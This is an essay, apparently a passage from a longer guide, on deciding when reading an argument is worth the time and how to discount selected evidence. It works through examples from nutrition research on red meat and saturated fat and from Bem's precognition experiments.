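Their other counterexample concerns attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of them also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose a draw from 100 tickets determines the payoffs, and in each choice the two options differ only on the same 11 tickets. If you learn that one of those 11 was drawn, both choices become a choice between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. You will then be willing to take the option you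 now reject in at least one of them, so you have a reason not to find out. Expected utility theory forbids this pair of preferences, but some decision theorists think it is reasonable, and Ahmed and Salow don't take sides.

They replace "look before you leap" with a principle they call Conditionality, which is to make your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so without giving anything up. Having this option can't hurt you, because you can still choose to act the same whatever the answer. You also don't have to learn the answer yourself. In their example, you program a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of, which you may never find out. Similarly, a researcher can resolve to change plans if two particular specialists confirm a proof and otherwise to carry on, which for Nina is better than reading the proof.

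### Overreacting, underreacting and ignoring weak evidence

Economists have studied which kinds of bad updating make information harmful. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2026) describes an act that earns 20 if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only if you are more than 60% confident in the claim. You start at 50% and receive a weak signal that should raise your confidence to about 56%. If you update correctly, you still do nothing, but if you overreact and go to 62.5%, you act and lose 1.9 on average. You would then have been better off without the signal.

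People who underreact miss opportunities, but information never leaves them worse off than no information would. However, they can do worse with detailed information than with a simpler summary. Suppose a test has three equally likely results, which should leave you 0%, 62.5% or 87.5% confident, but you always move only half as far from 50% as you should. You will act only on the best result and earn 4.6 on average. If someone merges the two favourable results into one that should leave you 75% confident, you will reach 62.5%, act on it, and earn 5 on average. A cautious reader may likewise do better with a specialist's verdict of "probably right" than with a finely graded review.

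The difference between the two mistakes is largest when someone is trying to exploit you. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) considers an adversary who knows how you misread evidence and offers you deals after you have seen some. If you overreact, the adversary can make your expected loss as large as they like by offering a deal that no correct reasoner would accept and raising the stakes. If you underreact to everything, they can't make you worse off on average than if you had refused every deal. Not updating at all is the extreme case of underreacting, so Alexander's policy on the Bronze Age is safe in this sense.

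That safety is limited, because Von Beringe and Whitmeyer assume that the reader's prior is right, and their guarantee requires the reader to underreact to every signal. A reader who discounts unwelcome arguments but accepts welcome ones too readily can still be exploited. They also cite research suggesting that people underreact in simple settings and overreact in complex ones. Technical arguments are among the most complex kinds of evidence, so readers should probably worry more about overreacting.

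*Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) gives a different reason for ignoring weak evidence. It models people who notice which way a piece of evidence points but not how strongly, and who keep track of it on a short scale, for example from −2 to +2. Each piece of evidence they register moves them one step. Very weak evidence moves them up and down almost equally often, whatever the truth is, so it mostly adds noise. If they must use one cut-off for every question they face, and most of the questions are reasonably well behaved, they do better on average by ignoring evidence below a certain strength.

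Ignoring weak evidence can lead to superstition. Some maternity nurses believe that a full moon brings on births. A busy night under a full moon seems like strong evidence for this, while a busy night without one is only weak evidence against it. People who ignore weak evidence will therefore notice the confirmations, miss most of the evidence against the effect, and end up believing in it whether or not it exists. Compte suggests that evaluating evidence in large batches would reduce the bias. A researcher who skips minor papers could do this by occasionally reading a review that counts all of them, including those that found nothing.

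### Reading without acting

The natural defence of Good is that you can always read an argument and then do what you would have done anyway. Neth raises this possibility about the stranger at the track, whom you could hear out and ignore. If you can really do this, reading can't make your decision worse or better, because you will act the same either way.

People could in theory look at information and then ignore it, but they often don't trust themselves to. Many teachers, for example, prefer to mark essays without seeing the students' names. Neth also mentions the common advice not to check your investments every day, because you might act on small fluctuations. Another of Neth's examples is a patient who sees a blood marker rise within the normal range and then wants unnecessary tests.

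Ignoring an argument you have read is most realistic when it bears on a single decision that you can make final before reading. A grant panelist who has already submitted their scores can safely read a provocative preprint. Ignoring the argument is much harder when the belief affects many small choices, such as which students to encourage or which odd results to follow up, because there is no single moment when you can set it aside.

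You can test yourself by writing down, before you read, what you plan to do and which findings would change it. These should be findings that you are able to check, such as a bug in your own code. If you later want to change the plan for a reason that isn't on the list, the argument has moved you in a way you didn't authorise. Suppose this happens with three of the next ten papers you read. You then can't count on reading without acting, and you should go back to asking how often your changes of mind are right. (Whether you should keep your *belief* after finding no flaw in an argument is a separate problem.)

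### What your time is worth

Even someone who meets all of Good's conditions has to spend time reading. Neth notes that the value of information lets you weigh learning more against acting now, and we can turn this into a rough stopping rule. Keep reading as long as

chance of changing your decision × average gain when you change it > cost of the remaining hours

The expected gain from reading an argument has to account for the cases in which it wrongly changes your mind. Suppose Nina and Omar are each working on a project when a paper appears arguing that their method can't succeed. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the paper is right. Abandoning either project would save 400 hours of work if the paper is right and waste 200 if it is wrong, so they should abandon their projects only if they are more than 33% confident that it is right.

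A paper like this convinces Omar 17% of the time, and it is right in 47% of those cases. When he abandons a project, he saves about 82 hours on average. Since 0.17 × 82 is about 14, he should be willing to spend up to 14 hours on the paper. After the paper convinces Nina, she should be only 11% confident that it is right, which is too little to justify abandoning anything. If she updates correctly, reading can't change her decision, and even ten minutes would be too long. If she instead abandons her project whenever a paper convinces her, she loses an average of 94 hours per paper she reads, not counting the reading time.

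Omar can do better still by reading in stages. Suppose the paper takes ten hours, and reading it straight through gains him about 4 hours on balance. In the first hour he can check whether the result applies to his kind of project. Half the time it doesn't, and he stops. When it does, the remaining nine hours of reading are worth about 28. His average reading time falls to 5.5 hours, and his net gain rises to about 8.5. This is the case for triage, which means using quick checks to decide which arguments deserve a full reading. Hours he has already spent don't count at any stage, so if he discovers after six hours that the theorem doesn't cover his method, he should stop reading.

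It's easy to cheat with this rule, because you estimate the chance that a paper will change your decision and can set it low for papers you dislike. Your own history is a better guide. If two of the last fifty papers you read changed what you did, 4% is a sensible starting point. The rule also gives authors a reason to exaggerate the stakes. A claim to have overturned all of physics can make almost any amount of reading look worthwhile, so it's better to use your own estimate of the gain than the author's.

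If no decision depends on an argument, then under the rule you would spend no time on it. You can still read it out of curiosity, or because other people will rely on your opinion.

### Whether to answer fringe arguments in detail

A large part of Alexander's case for studying arguments he expects to be wrong is that other people rely on him. He once wrote 25,000 words on ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms that many people promoted as a Covid treatment. Chris Kavanagh, a psychologist who co-hosts the podcast Decoding the Gurus, made fun of this on Twitter, and Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten. As Alexander understands him, Kavanagh thinks that health authorities would have adopted the drug if studies had supported it, and that evaluating the evidence at all suggests both sides might have some.

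Alexander answers that about thirty studies did support ivermectin, that the first few meta-analyses found it worked, and that several countries adopted it. He attributes the positive results to fraud, bad methods, publication bias and perhaps patients who had worms, but says people who have seen the studies can't be expected to guess this. As a teenager, he saw the "underwater pyramids" that Graham Hancock wrote about while scuba diving. The sceptics he read called believers stupid or racist, and none of them explained how natural processes can produce rocks that look so artificial. He blames them for the five years he wasted on the idea.

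Alexander says he had made up his mind about ivermectin before he began his long review, so the stopping rule would not have justified the review as a way to decide. He also defends it as practice. When experts nearly all agree, you can try to work out the answer yourself and then see whether you got it right. He thinks people need this practice because trusting the experts often doesn't settle a question. When he wanted to know whether a severe premenstrual disorder was specific to certain cultures, he found a Slate article that cited five studies for the claim and a Vox article that cited about five against it, and each article accused the other side of sexism.

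Kavanagh explained his concerns more fully in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The seductiveness of secular gurus* (2026), though not in reply to Alexander. He doesn't object to people consuming any content critically, but he thinks most people consume it for entertainment and acquire an illusion of expertise without the dull work of handling data sets and repeatedly getting things wrong. He also thinks laypeople struggle to distinguish someone who summarises research responsibly from someone who is good at seeming to.

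This is a serious problem for the practice argument. In a LessWrong discussion, *on investigating conspiracy theories*, a scientist who uses statistics every day admitted they couldn't evaluate medical papers beyond basics such as sample size. Another commenter struggled to think of any claim that proved true after nearly all the relevant experts had studied it at length and denounced it as a conspiracy theory, and advised people who know they are unsophisticated not to second-guess the mainstream. But a third pointed out that ivermectin didn't belong in this category at first, because published meta-analyses had favoured it. The advice to trust experts was much less useful before they had finished studying the drug.

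Kavanagh is probably right about most readers and Alexander about a few writers. One person who works through thirty studies can save thousands of others the work, so the gain in the stopping rule includes the benefit to them. Whether to publish the result depends on how many readers already believe the theory. Suppose a detailed answer persuades half of the believers to drop the theory but convinces 1% of the other readers that it has merit. The answer will reduce belief overall only if more than about 2% of its readers already believed the theory. A reply to a theory that has reached only you, by email, would fail this test, but Alexander's ivermectin review probably passed it, since whole countries had adopted the drug.

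## Find out how an argument in nutrition science was selected

If an argument rests on one striking result, how much you should update on it depends on how the author found that result. A success in the only test a researcher ran is much better evidence than the best result from twenty tests, even if the numbers in the two papers are identical.

### The best of twenty tests

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A test with 80% power will reach significance 80% of the time when there is an effect of the expected size. A significant result from one such test therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16, and should raise a prior of 10% to 64%.

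Now suppose a researcher runs twenty independent tests of the same claim and shows you only one, which reached significance. You have learned only that at least one of the twenty succeeded. If the effect is real, this was practically certain to happen. If it isn't, the chance that all twenty tests come out negative is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.64, or about 1.6, so your probability should rise only from 10% to about 15%.

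Running twenty tests does no harm if the researcher reports them all. If the effect were real, about sixteen should have reached significance, so reporting that only one did would give readers overwhelming evidence against the claim.

Analyses of the same data are seldom independent, which changes the numbers. If the twenty analyses are so alike that they always agree, the researcher has in effect run one test, and the ratio is 16 again. Most real cases are somewhere between full agreement and independence. The middle row of this table treats twenty overlapping analyses as worth four independent ones, and the figure of four is invented.

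| What you know | Chance if the effect is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only test was significant | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% |
| At least one of 20 overlapping tests was significant | 99.8% | 18.5% | 5.4 | 37% |
| At least one of 20 independent tests was significant | nearly 100% | 64% | 1.6 | 15% |

Overlap between analyses makes a hand-picked result somewhat more informative, but it also makes agreement between them weaker evidence. Authors often say that their finding held up in many alternative analyses. If all of those analyses used the same participants and the same unreliable food questionnaire, the agreement adds little.

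### Filtered evidence and rules for admitting it

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer trying to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave things out. If there are enough signs to choose from, and you update on each one as if you had come across it yourself, the arguer can make you believe anything.

His simpler example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says your confidence that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, you should be 89% confident. If the speaker planned to name three heads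 at random whenever there were at least three, you should be 59% confident. If the speaker named every head, the other seven flips were tails, and you should be 6% confident.

You have learned that this speaker, who chooses arguments in this way, said these words. In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky says that your confidence should rise with each point the clever arguer makes, because each one shows that the arguer had more to offer, and drop sharply when the arguer stops. When you read a published paper, its author has already finished arguing. If the author could have tried hundreds of analyses and the best one only just reached significance, the result is weaker than you would expect if the claim were true and important.

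Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore evidence you dislike. If a paper on red meat annoys you, you have probably followed the dispute for a while and already know your own side's best evidence. You then have no reason to suppose the author is hiding further points in your favour, and the paper's facts still count. Selection is most dangerous when you are new to a question and have heard only one side.

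Courts deal with selection partly by hearing both sides, so that someone has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two opposed advocates are almost as good as one curious investigator when there are only two possible answers, but many real questions have more. Courts also exclude some kinds of evidence, such as most hearsay, even though hearsay is often true. Accounting rules protect investors similarly by limiting how many ways a company can present its key figures and making it possible to punish people whose figures are misleading.

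Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its admirers often called it the most innovative company in America. This may even have been true, but it drew attention away from the risks Enron was taking. An investor who ignored such praise and waited for evidence that was harder to manipulate would have missed very little. (Enron also broke the accounting rules, so these aren't foolproof either.)

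Most readers can't work out how each piece of evidence was filtered and discount it accordingly, as an ideal reasoner would. If you notice a fact only because someone expected it to mislead you, updating on it will probably make your beliefs less accurate, while ignoring it leaves them as they were. Excluding a whole class of evidence can therefore be sensible, for the same reason that Neth's Ann should sometimes refuse to look at a coin.

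A reader of nutrition research can apply a comparable rule by giving weight only to results that an author couldn't easily have produced by choosing among analyses. The clearest examples are results from preregistered studies, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data. But strict rules also exclude good evidence. Nobody has randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years, so a reader who accepted only randomised trials would have ignored most of the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

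### Fifty ingredients from a cookbook

Nutrition researchers have many results to choose from. A large survey may record what people say they eat and dozens of facts about their health, and each pairing of a food with a disease is a possible paper.

For *Is everything we eat associated with cancer?* (2013), Schoenfeld and Ioannidis picked 50 common ingredients from random recipes in a cookbook and found recent studies of cancer risk for 40 of them. Of 264 assessments in individual studies, 103 concluded that the food raised the risk of cancer and 88 that it lowered it, 72% in total. Yet three-quarters of the risk estimates had weak statistical support or none. Statistically significant results were also more likely to appear in the abstract, so someone who reads only abstracts sees evidence that has been selected a second time.

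The claimed effects were large. Among studies that reported a raised risk, the median relative risk was 2.20, meaning that people who ate more of the food got cancer 2.2 times as often as those who ate less. Among studies that reported a lowered risk, it was 0.52. Schoenfeld and Ioannidis also found 36 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. These produced only 13 reports of a raised or lowered risk, and the median relative risk across the meta-analyses was 0.96.

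The middle half of the pooled estimates lay between 0.85 and 1.10, so effects as large as those in the individual studies must have been uncommon. The median alone couldn't show this, because harmful and protective foods would cancel out in it. We can't tell from this range which foods matter, but if you read in a single study that a common ingredient doubles your risk of cancer, the figure will probably shrink a lot when someone pools it with results from other studies.

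### 1,208 analyses of red meat

Selection can happen even when researchers study only one food. Dena Zeraatkar and colleagues at McMaster University showed how much room there is for it when studying whether people who eat more unprocessed red meat die sooner. Their paper, *Grilling the data*, used specification curve analysis, which means running every reasonable analysis of a dataset, or a random sample of them, and looking at the full range of results.

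The analysis started from a published review of 15 papers on meat consumption, covering 24 cohorts. A cohort study follows people who chose their own diets and records what happens to them. Meat-eaters may also smoke more or exercise less, so researchers must choose which such differences to adjust for. The papers used 70 distinct methods, which differed in the statistical model, in the characteristics adjusted for, and in whether they treated meat consumption as a continuous quantity or sorted people into groups.

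John Mandrola, a cardiologist, wrote in The Hospitalist that these choices could be combined in about 10 quadrillion ways. To make the work feasible, the team drew 20 random sets of characteristics to adjust for, which left about 1,400 analyses. They dropped about 200 because the results were implausibly imprecise. The remaining 1,208 used data from 10,661 participants in a US health survey from 2007 to 2014.

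Each analysis produced a hazard ratio, the death rate among people who ate more red meat divided by the rate among those who ate less. The median hazard ratio in the published papers was 1.14, which suggests slight harm.

| Result of the 1,208 analyses | |
|---|---|
| Median hazard ratio | 0.94 |
| Middle half of the hazard ratios | 0.83 to 1.05 |
| Lowest and highest | 0.51 and 1.75 |
| Below 1 (fewer deaths with more meat) | 773 (64%) |
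| 1 or above | 435 (36%) |
| Statistically significant | 48 (4%) |
| Significant, with fewer deaths | 40 |
| Significant, with more deaths | 8 |

Forty significant analyses of this survey suggested that red meat prolongs life and eight suggested that it shortens life, so a researcher could have picked one to support either conclusion, described its methods truthfully and cited a published precedent for each choice. Zeraatkar, Wang and Patel suggest in *Interpreting the results of observational studies* that differences in method may explain why published results on red meat are inconsistent.

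Zeraatkar told Mandrola that 4% is about what you would expect if red meat had no effect on how long people live. In that case, about 5% of the analyses, or 60, should reach significance by chance. The match is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems, because every analysis used the same people. A chance difference, such as unusually healthy meat-eaters in this survey, would affect many of the analyses at once, so the count could easily have been far from 60 even if meat had no effect. For the same reason, the 40 favourable results are much weaker evidence that meat is good for you than 40 independent results would be.

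A survey of this size could also miss a small harm. If an analysis had only a 10% chance of detecting the true effect, a non-significant result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and should hardly change your mind.

There is also reason to doubt that all 1,208 analyses were equally good. Each analytic choice came from a peer-reviewed paper, but many of the combinations were new. Some adjustments can hide a real effect. If red meat kills people partly by raising their cholesterol, comparing only people with the same cholesterol removes part of the harm from the estimate. The published median of 1.14 could differ from the new median of 0.94 because the published figures came from many cohorts and the new ones from a single survey, not because researchers buried favourable results.

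So the study is much better evidence that the answer depends on the analyst's choices than that red meat is harmless. Mandrola concludes that readers of any observational study should ask whether the finding would hold up under other plausible analyses. Readers usually can't tell, because few such studies are preregistered.

### How often cohort studies agree with trials

Cohort studies might be useless if analysts can get almost any answer out of them. Lukas Schwingshackl and his colleagues at the University of Freiburg have tested this by comparing cohort studies with randomised trials, in which researchers assign diets or supplements by chance. They divide the trial's relative risk by the cohort study's. A ratio of 1 means the two agree exactly, and one above 1 means the cohort study made the diet look better than the trial did.

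The group published its first comparison in 2021. It has since published a replication, *Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Beyerbach and colleagues, 2024), and a study of individual pairs, *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues, 2025). The last column gives the range in which the ratio for a new pair should fall 95% of the time.

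| Comparison | What it paired | Average ratio | Range for a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwingshackl and colleagues, 2021 | Reviews of trials with separate reviews of cohort studies | 1.09 | 0.81 to 1.46 |
| Stadelmaier and colleagues, 2024 | Trials and cohort studies from the same review | 1.04 | 0.77 to 1.41 |
| Stadelmaier and colleagues, 2025 | One trial with one cohort study | 1.00 | 0.64 to 1.56 |

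The averages are very close to 1, which is hard to explain if cohort studies are mostly noise or invention. In the 2025 study, which had 64 pairs, both trials and cohort studies found that a Mediterranean diet lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes and that vitamin D has no effect on breast cancer.

Agreement in individual cases is much weaker. In the 2025 study, the trial and the cohort study pointed in the same direction in only 32 of the 54 pairs that measured whether people got a disease or died, although many of those effects were close to zero, where the direction means little. In the 2024 replication, a pair passed a strict test of agreement if both results were significant in the same direction, or if neither was significant and both were precise enough to rule out a large effect. Only 15 of 79 pairs passed. Many of the others may have failed because the trials were small rather than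 because the results really conflicted.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. In the 2024 replication, the average ratio was 1.10 when the cohort studies suggested a benefit and 0.88 when they suggested harm or no effect. In both cases, the trial results were closer to no effect than the cohort results. Researchers would produce this pattern if they tended to publish their more striking analyses, though chance errors in the cohort results would produce some of it too.

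The published median of 1.14 for red meat looks rather uncertain. If trials differed from cohort studies by as much as they did in the 2024 replication, they could find anything from 0.88, a modest benefit, to 1.61, a serious harm. Even this range may be too narrow, because most of the pairs in the replication were about vitamins and minerals, which are easier to study than red meat.

### Whether the two studies asked the same question

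Much of the disagreement comes from pairing trials with cohort studies of a different question. Stadelmaier and colleagues found the clearest gap, an average ratio of 1.20, where the trials gave people supplements and the cohort studies measured participants' blood levels of a nutrient. People in a vitamin D trial may already have had enough of it, while a cohort study includes seriously deficient people, who may be ill or rarely go outdoors. Both results could be correct, because low vitamin D can accompany disease even if pills don't help people who aren't deficient.

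Trials and cohort studies can also enroll different kinds of people. The trial evidence on the Mediterranean diet and breast cancer came from women aged 60 to 80 at high risk of heart disease, only 35 of whom got breast cancer. The cohort studies followed younger, healthier women and recorded 35,338 cases. The trial and cohort results were one of the two worst mismatches in the 2024 replication, but there was little reason to expect them to agree.

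The 2025 study matched its pairs more closely. The average ratio was 1.06 among the ten pairs that were more or less identical and 1.36 among the five that were only broadly similar. For the broadly similar pairs, there was so much uncertainty that the ratio for a new pair could be anywhere from 0.29 to 6.30.

Better matching doesn't correct any flaws in the studies themselves. Six pairs consisted of a trial at low risk of bias and one of the better-rated cohort studies, and their average ratio was 1.27. Ten pairs consisted of such a trial and a cohort study at high risk of bias, and their average ratio was 1.00. We would expect the better cohort studies to agree more closely with good trials, but here they agreed less closely. With so few pairs, the difference could be chance, or the biases in the weaker cohort studies may have cancelled out.

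*Best (but oft forgotten) practices* recommends that researchers who use cohort data begin by specifying a target trial, the randomised trial they would have liked to run. The specification has to state who would eat what, for how long, and instead of what. "Does red meat shorten life?" is too vague to have a single answer, because the same person could easily benefit from replacing beef with lentils but be harmed by replacing it with white bread.

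### The dispute over red meat and saturated fat

In 2019, an international group called NutriRECS recommended in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that adults keep eating red and processed meat as they do now. This surprised people because most health bodies advised eating less. NutriRECS rated its recommendation as weak and the evidence as low-certainty, and 3 of the 14 panel members dissented.

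The panel and its critics disagreed at least as much about how to judge evidence as about the facts. The panel used GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence in which trials start at high certainty and observational studies at low. Almost all the evidence on meat and death comes from cohort studies, which are observational, so it was likely to be rated low. The panel also gave weight to how much people enjoy meat. Someone who accepts the same studies but thinks a small and uncertain risk is worth avoiding can reasonably recommend eating less meat.

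The US government changed its dietary advice in January 2026. An advisory committee had recommended eating less red and processed meat and replacing butter with vegetable oils. The Department of Health and Human Services rejected both recommendations in *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, and accepted only 14 of the committee's 56 recommendations in full and 12 in part. The department accused the committee of filtering the evidence through concerns about health equity, and commissioned new reviews from scientists it chose. Either group may have been selective, so the accusation doesn't settle who was right.

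HHS's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* list red meat among the recommended proteins, favour full-fat dairy, and allow butter and beef tallow for cooking. Undark (2026) quotes the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., as declaring an end to "the war on saturated fats". But the guidelines still recommend that saturated fat generally provide no more than 10% of calories, or about 22 grams for someone who eats 2,000 calories a day. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain roughly 21 grams, which leaves almost nothing for meat or cheese.

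Other bodies have not endorsed the new advice. Halpern (2026), in *Butter, Beef Tallow, and LDL*, interviewed a nutrition specialist about why the National Lipid Association still recommends plant oils for patients at risk of heart disease. In October 2026, the American College of Cardiology stated that a person's overall eating pattern matters more than any single food (Fitness, Health and Nutrition, *A New Cardiology Statement Takes On Decades of Conflicting Diet Advice*, 2026).

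Some of the same people worked on several of these documents, so there are fewer independent opinions than documents. Zeraatkar worked on the reviews for NutriRECS, so her reanalysis doesn't add an independent opinion. Frank Hu of Harvard, who chaired the cardiologists' panel, has co-written many of the cohort studies that link red meat to disease, and he strongly criticised NutriRECS in 2019. None of this shows that either of them is wrong, but a non-specialist should treat them as advocates for two sides and pay most attention to what both sides accept.

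They accept quite a lot about saturated fat. Bradley Johnston, who led NutriRECS, is also the corresponding author of a recent review of 17 saturated fat trials with more than 66,000 adults. Miller (2026) gives the review's main estimates in the Epoch Times article *护心关键不是少吃奶油 而是换对油*. Cutting down on saturated fat would prevent about 6 deaths, 12 heart attacks and 8 strokes over five years for every 1,000 people at high cardiovascular risk. Among healthy adults, it would prevent only about one death or heart attack, which the researchers considered too small a benefit to matter. What people ate instead also mattered, and polyunsaturated fats, such as those in plant oils and nuts, worked better than starch.

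Johnston, a well-known sceptic of dietary advice, thus agrees with the lipid specialists that high-risk patients should replace butter with plant oil. Sceptics have little motive to select evidence for that conclusion, so it is more credible coming from Johnston than from a long-standing opponent of butter. A patient with heart disease can act on it without waiting for the next paper. A healthy forty-year-old has much less at stake and, by the stopping rule for reading, shouldn't spend many hours on the question.

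### What to do with the next reanalysis

Someone will eventually publish a clever new analysis of an existing cohort and conclude that red meat is deadly, or that it is harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled analyst who sets out to find a significant harm succeeds 90% of the time if red meat is harmful and 70% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a finding of harm should move a reader from 50% to 56% confidence that red meat is harmful. If a rival with the same success rates then publishes the opposite result, the reader should return to 50%. A reader who gives full weight to each paper will instead change their mind each time, as Alexander did over Velikovsky.

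Most non-specialists can reasonably treat these small shifts as zero, provided they do so whether or not they like the conclusion, which takes some care to check. They don't need to find a flaw in the new paper. The 1,208 analyses already showed that competent choices can produce results from 0.51 to 1.75, so readers learn very little from one more result within that range.

If a large preregistered trial randomly assigned people to eat red meat or a named replacement, counted deaths or heart attacks, and had 80% power, a significant harm should raise a reader's confidence that red meat is harmful from 50% to 94%. A null result should lower it to 17%. Real diet trials usually have less power because participants drift back to their old habits. With 30% power, a null result should lower the reader's confidence only from 50% to 42%. A trial that measures cholesterol instead of deaths is easier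 to run, but it doesn't show how much the change in cholesterol matters.

Such a trial of red meat may never happen, since it would have to keep thousands of people on their assigned diets for years. Cohort studies could still shift a non-specialist's view if researchers gave up their freedom to choose among analyses. For example, they could publish a single analysis plan and then apply it to deaths that haven't occurred yet. A new specification curve would also be worth taking seriously if it covered many large cohorts and used only analyses that Hu's side and Zeraatkar's side had both approved beforehand. If nearly all of those analyses pointed the same way, neither side could blame the result on the other's choices.

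Readers should also respond when someone finds a serious error in a study their current view depends on. If a trial failed to randomise its participants properly, anyone who was relying on it should become less confident, regardless of who found the error or why. The number of errors critics report can still mislead, because critics choose which studies to search.

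## Weigh a striking result against its field's record in social psychology

You can usually find out how well similar results from the same field have held up, even though you often can't tell how many analyses an author tried before publishing one. In social psychology, this record is more informative than most single papers. It was much less well known in 2011, when two eminent psychologists asked readers to accept very surprising results. Daryl Bem reported that people can sense the future, and hardly anyone believed him. Daniel Kahneman, who had won a Nobel prize in economics, told readers that they had to believe some startling findings about unconscious influences on behaviour, and many did.

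### Bem's evidence for precognition

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, that tested whether well-known psychological effects also work backwards in time. For example, practising a list of words helps people recall it later, so Bem tested people's recall first and had them practise some of the words afterwards. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant evidence of precognition. If there were no effect, combined results this strong would occur about once in 75 billion attempts.

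In the first experiment, 100 Cornell students each saw two curtains on a screen 36 times and guessed each time which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, the students guessed right 53.1% of the time (p = 0.01). For all other pictures, they were right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance.

By the standards of 2011, it was hard to say what was wrong with Bem's paper. He had chosen his sample size to give 80% power, used simple statistical tests, and published in the leading journal of social psychology. He could also cite a review of 309 earlier precognition experiments by 62 investigators. According to the review, it would take 46 unpublished null results for every published study to cancel out the effect. Even Alan Turing had called the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming" in 1950, a remark quoted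 in *A Skeptical Eye on Psi* (Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues, 2017).

Most psychologists rejected the conclusion anyway. In a 1979 survey that Bem cites, 34% of psychologists declared psi (telepathy, precognition and similar powers) impossible, compared with 2% of professors in other subjects. Bem accepted that critics could demand unusually strong evidence, since nobody had a theory of how precognition might work. But he didn't think this justified rejecting all evidence in advance.

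### The Bayesian critique

In the best-known reply, *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam made three main criticisms.

Wagenmakers and colleagues first argued that Bem had partly been exploring his data. His first experiment included erotic, neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and only the erotic ones gave a result above chance. If the positive pictures had done so instead, he could have offered a different explanation. Bem had advised young psychologists to examine their data from every angle and go on a "fishing expedition". Wagenmakers and colleagues accept this kind of exploration, but think researchers should disclose it and then test any findings on new data. The problem is the same as with the red meat analyses, except that readers couldn't see how many other analyses Bem might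 have reported.

Their second criticism concerned the prior. They imagined a gambler who can foresee the colour at roulette 53.1% of the time, starts with 100 euros and bets 10 euros per spin. This gambler would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million euros before going broke. Since casinos still make money, either precognition doesn't work there or it is much weaker than Bem reported. To show how much a low prior matters, they set the prior probability of precognition at 10⁻²⁰. A flawless experiment whose results were 19 times as likely with precognition as without it would raise that probability only to 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹.

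Finally, they argued that p-values exaggerate the evidence. They instead used Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios averaged over the possible sizes of the effect. The first experiment had a p-value of 0.01 but a Bayes factor of only about 1.6 in favour of precognition. Of ten key tests, one gave substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six gave hardly any either way.

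In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem, Utts and Johnson answered that the critics had made unrealistic assumptions about the size of the effect, and that more reasonable ones gave strong evidence for psi. The assumed size matters because a small effect counts as a partial failure in a test designed around large ones. Few readers could judge which assumptions were better. But both sides calculated their Bayes factors as if the experiments had been sound, and a reader didn't have to accept that.

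### How a possible flaw limits the evidence

A general way to allow for hidden flaws comes from research on catastrophic risks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The authors of the report have really estimated the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

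P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is an optimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

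The same reasoning limits what a p-value can tell you, because a p-value also takes for granted that the study was sound. Let f be the chance that flawed methods would produce the result without any real effect. The probability of seeing the result when there is no effect is then at least f. The probability of seeing it when there is an effect is at most 1. Therefore

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / f

The table uses an invented f of 10% and assumes that a real effect would be certain to produce the result.

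| p-value | Highest possible ratio if the study is certainly sound | Highest possible ratio with a 10% chance of a flaw that produces the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Bem's combined result | 75 billion | 10 |

A reader who had given precognition a one-in-a-million chance should therefore have gone no higher than about one in 100,000, however small the p-value.

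Adding participants doesn't raise this limit. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculate that about 2,000 participants with results like those in Bem's first experiment would overcome even their prior of 10⁻²⁰, provided that the researchers fixed every choice in advance and took the utmost care. Their conclusion depends almost entirely on that condition. With even a one-in-a-million chance of a hidden flaw that could produce the result, the ratio could not exceed a million, and the probability of precognition would stay below 10⁻¹³.

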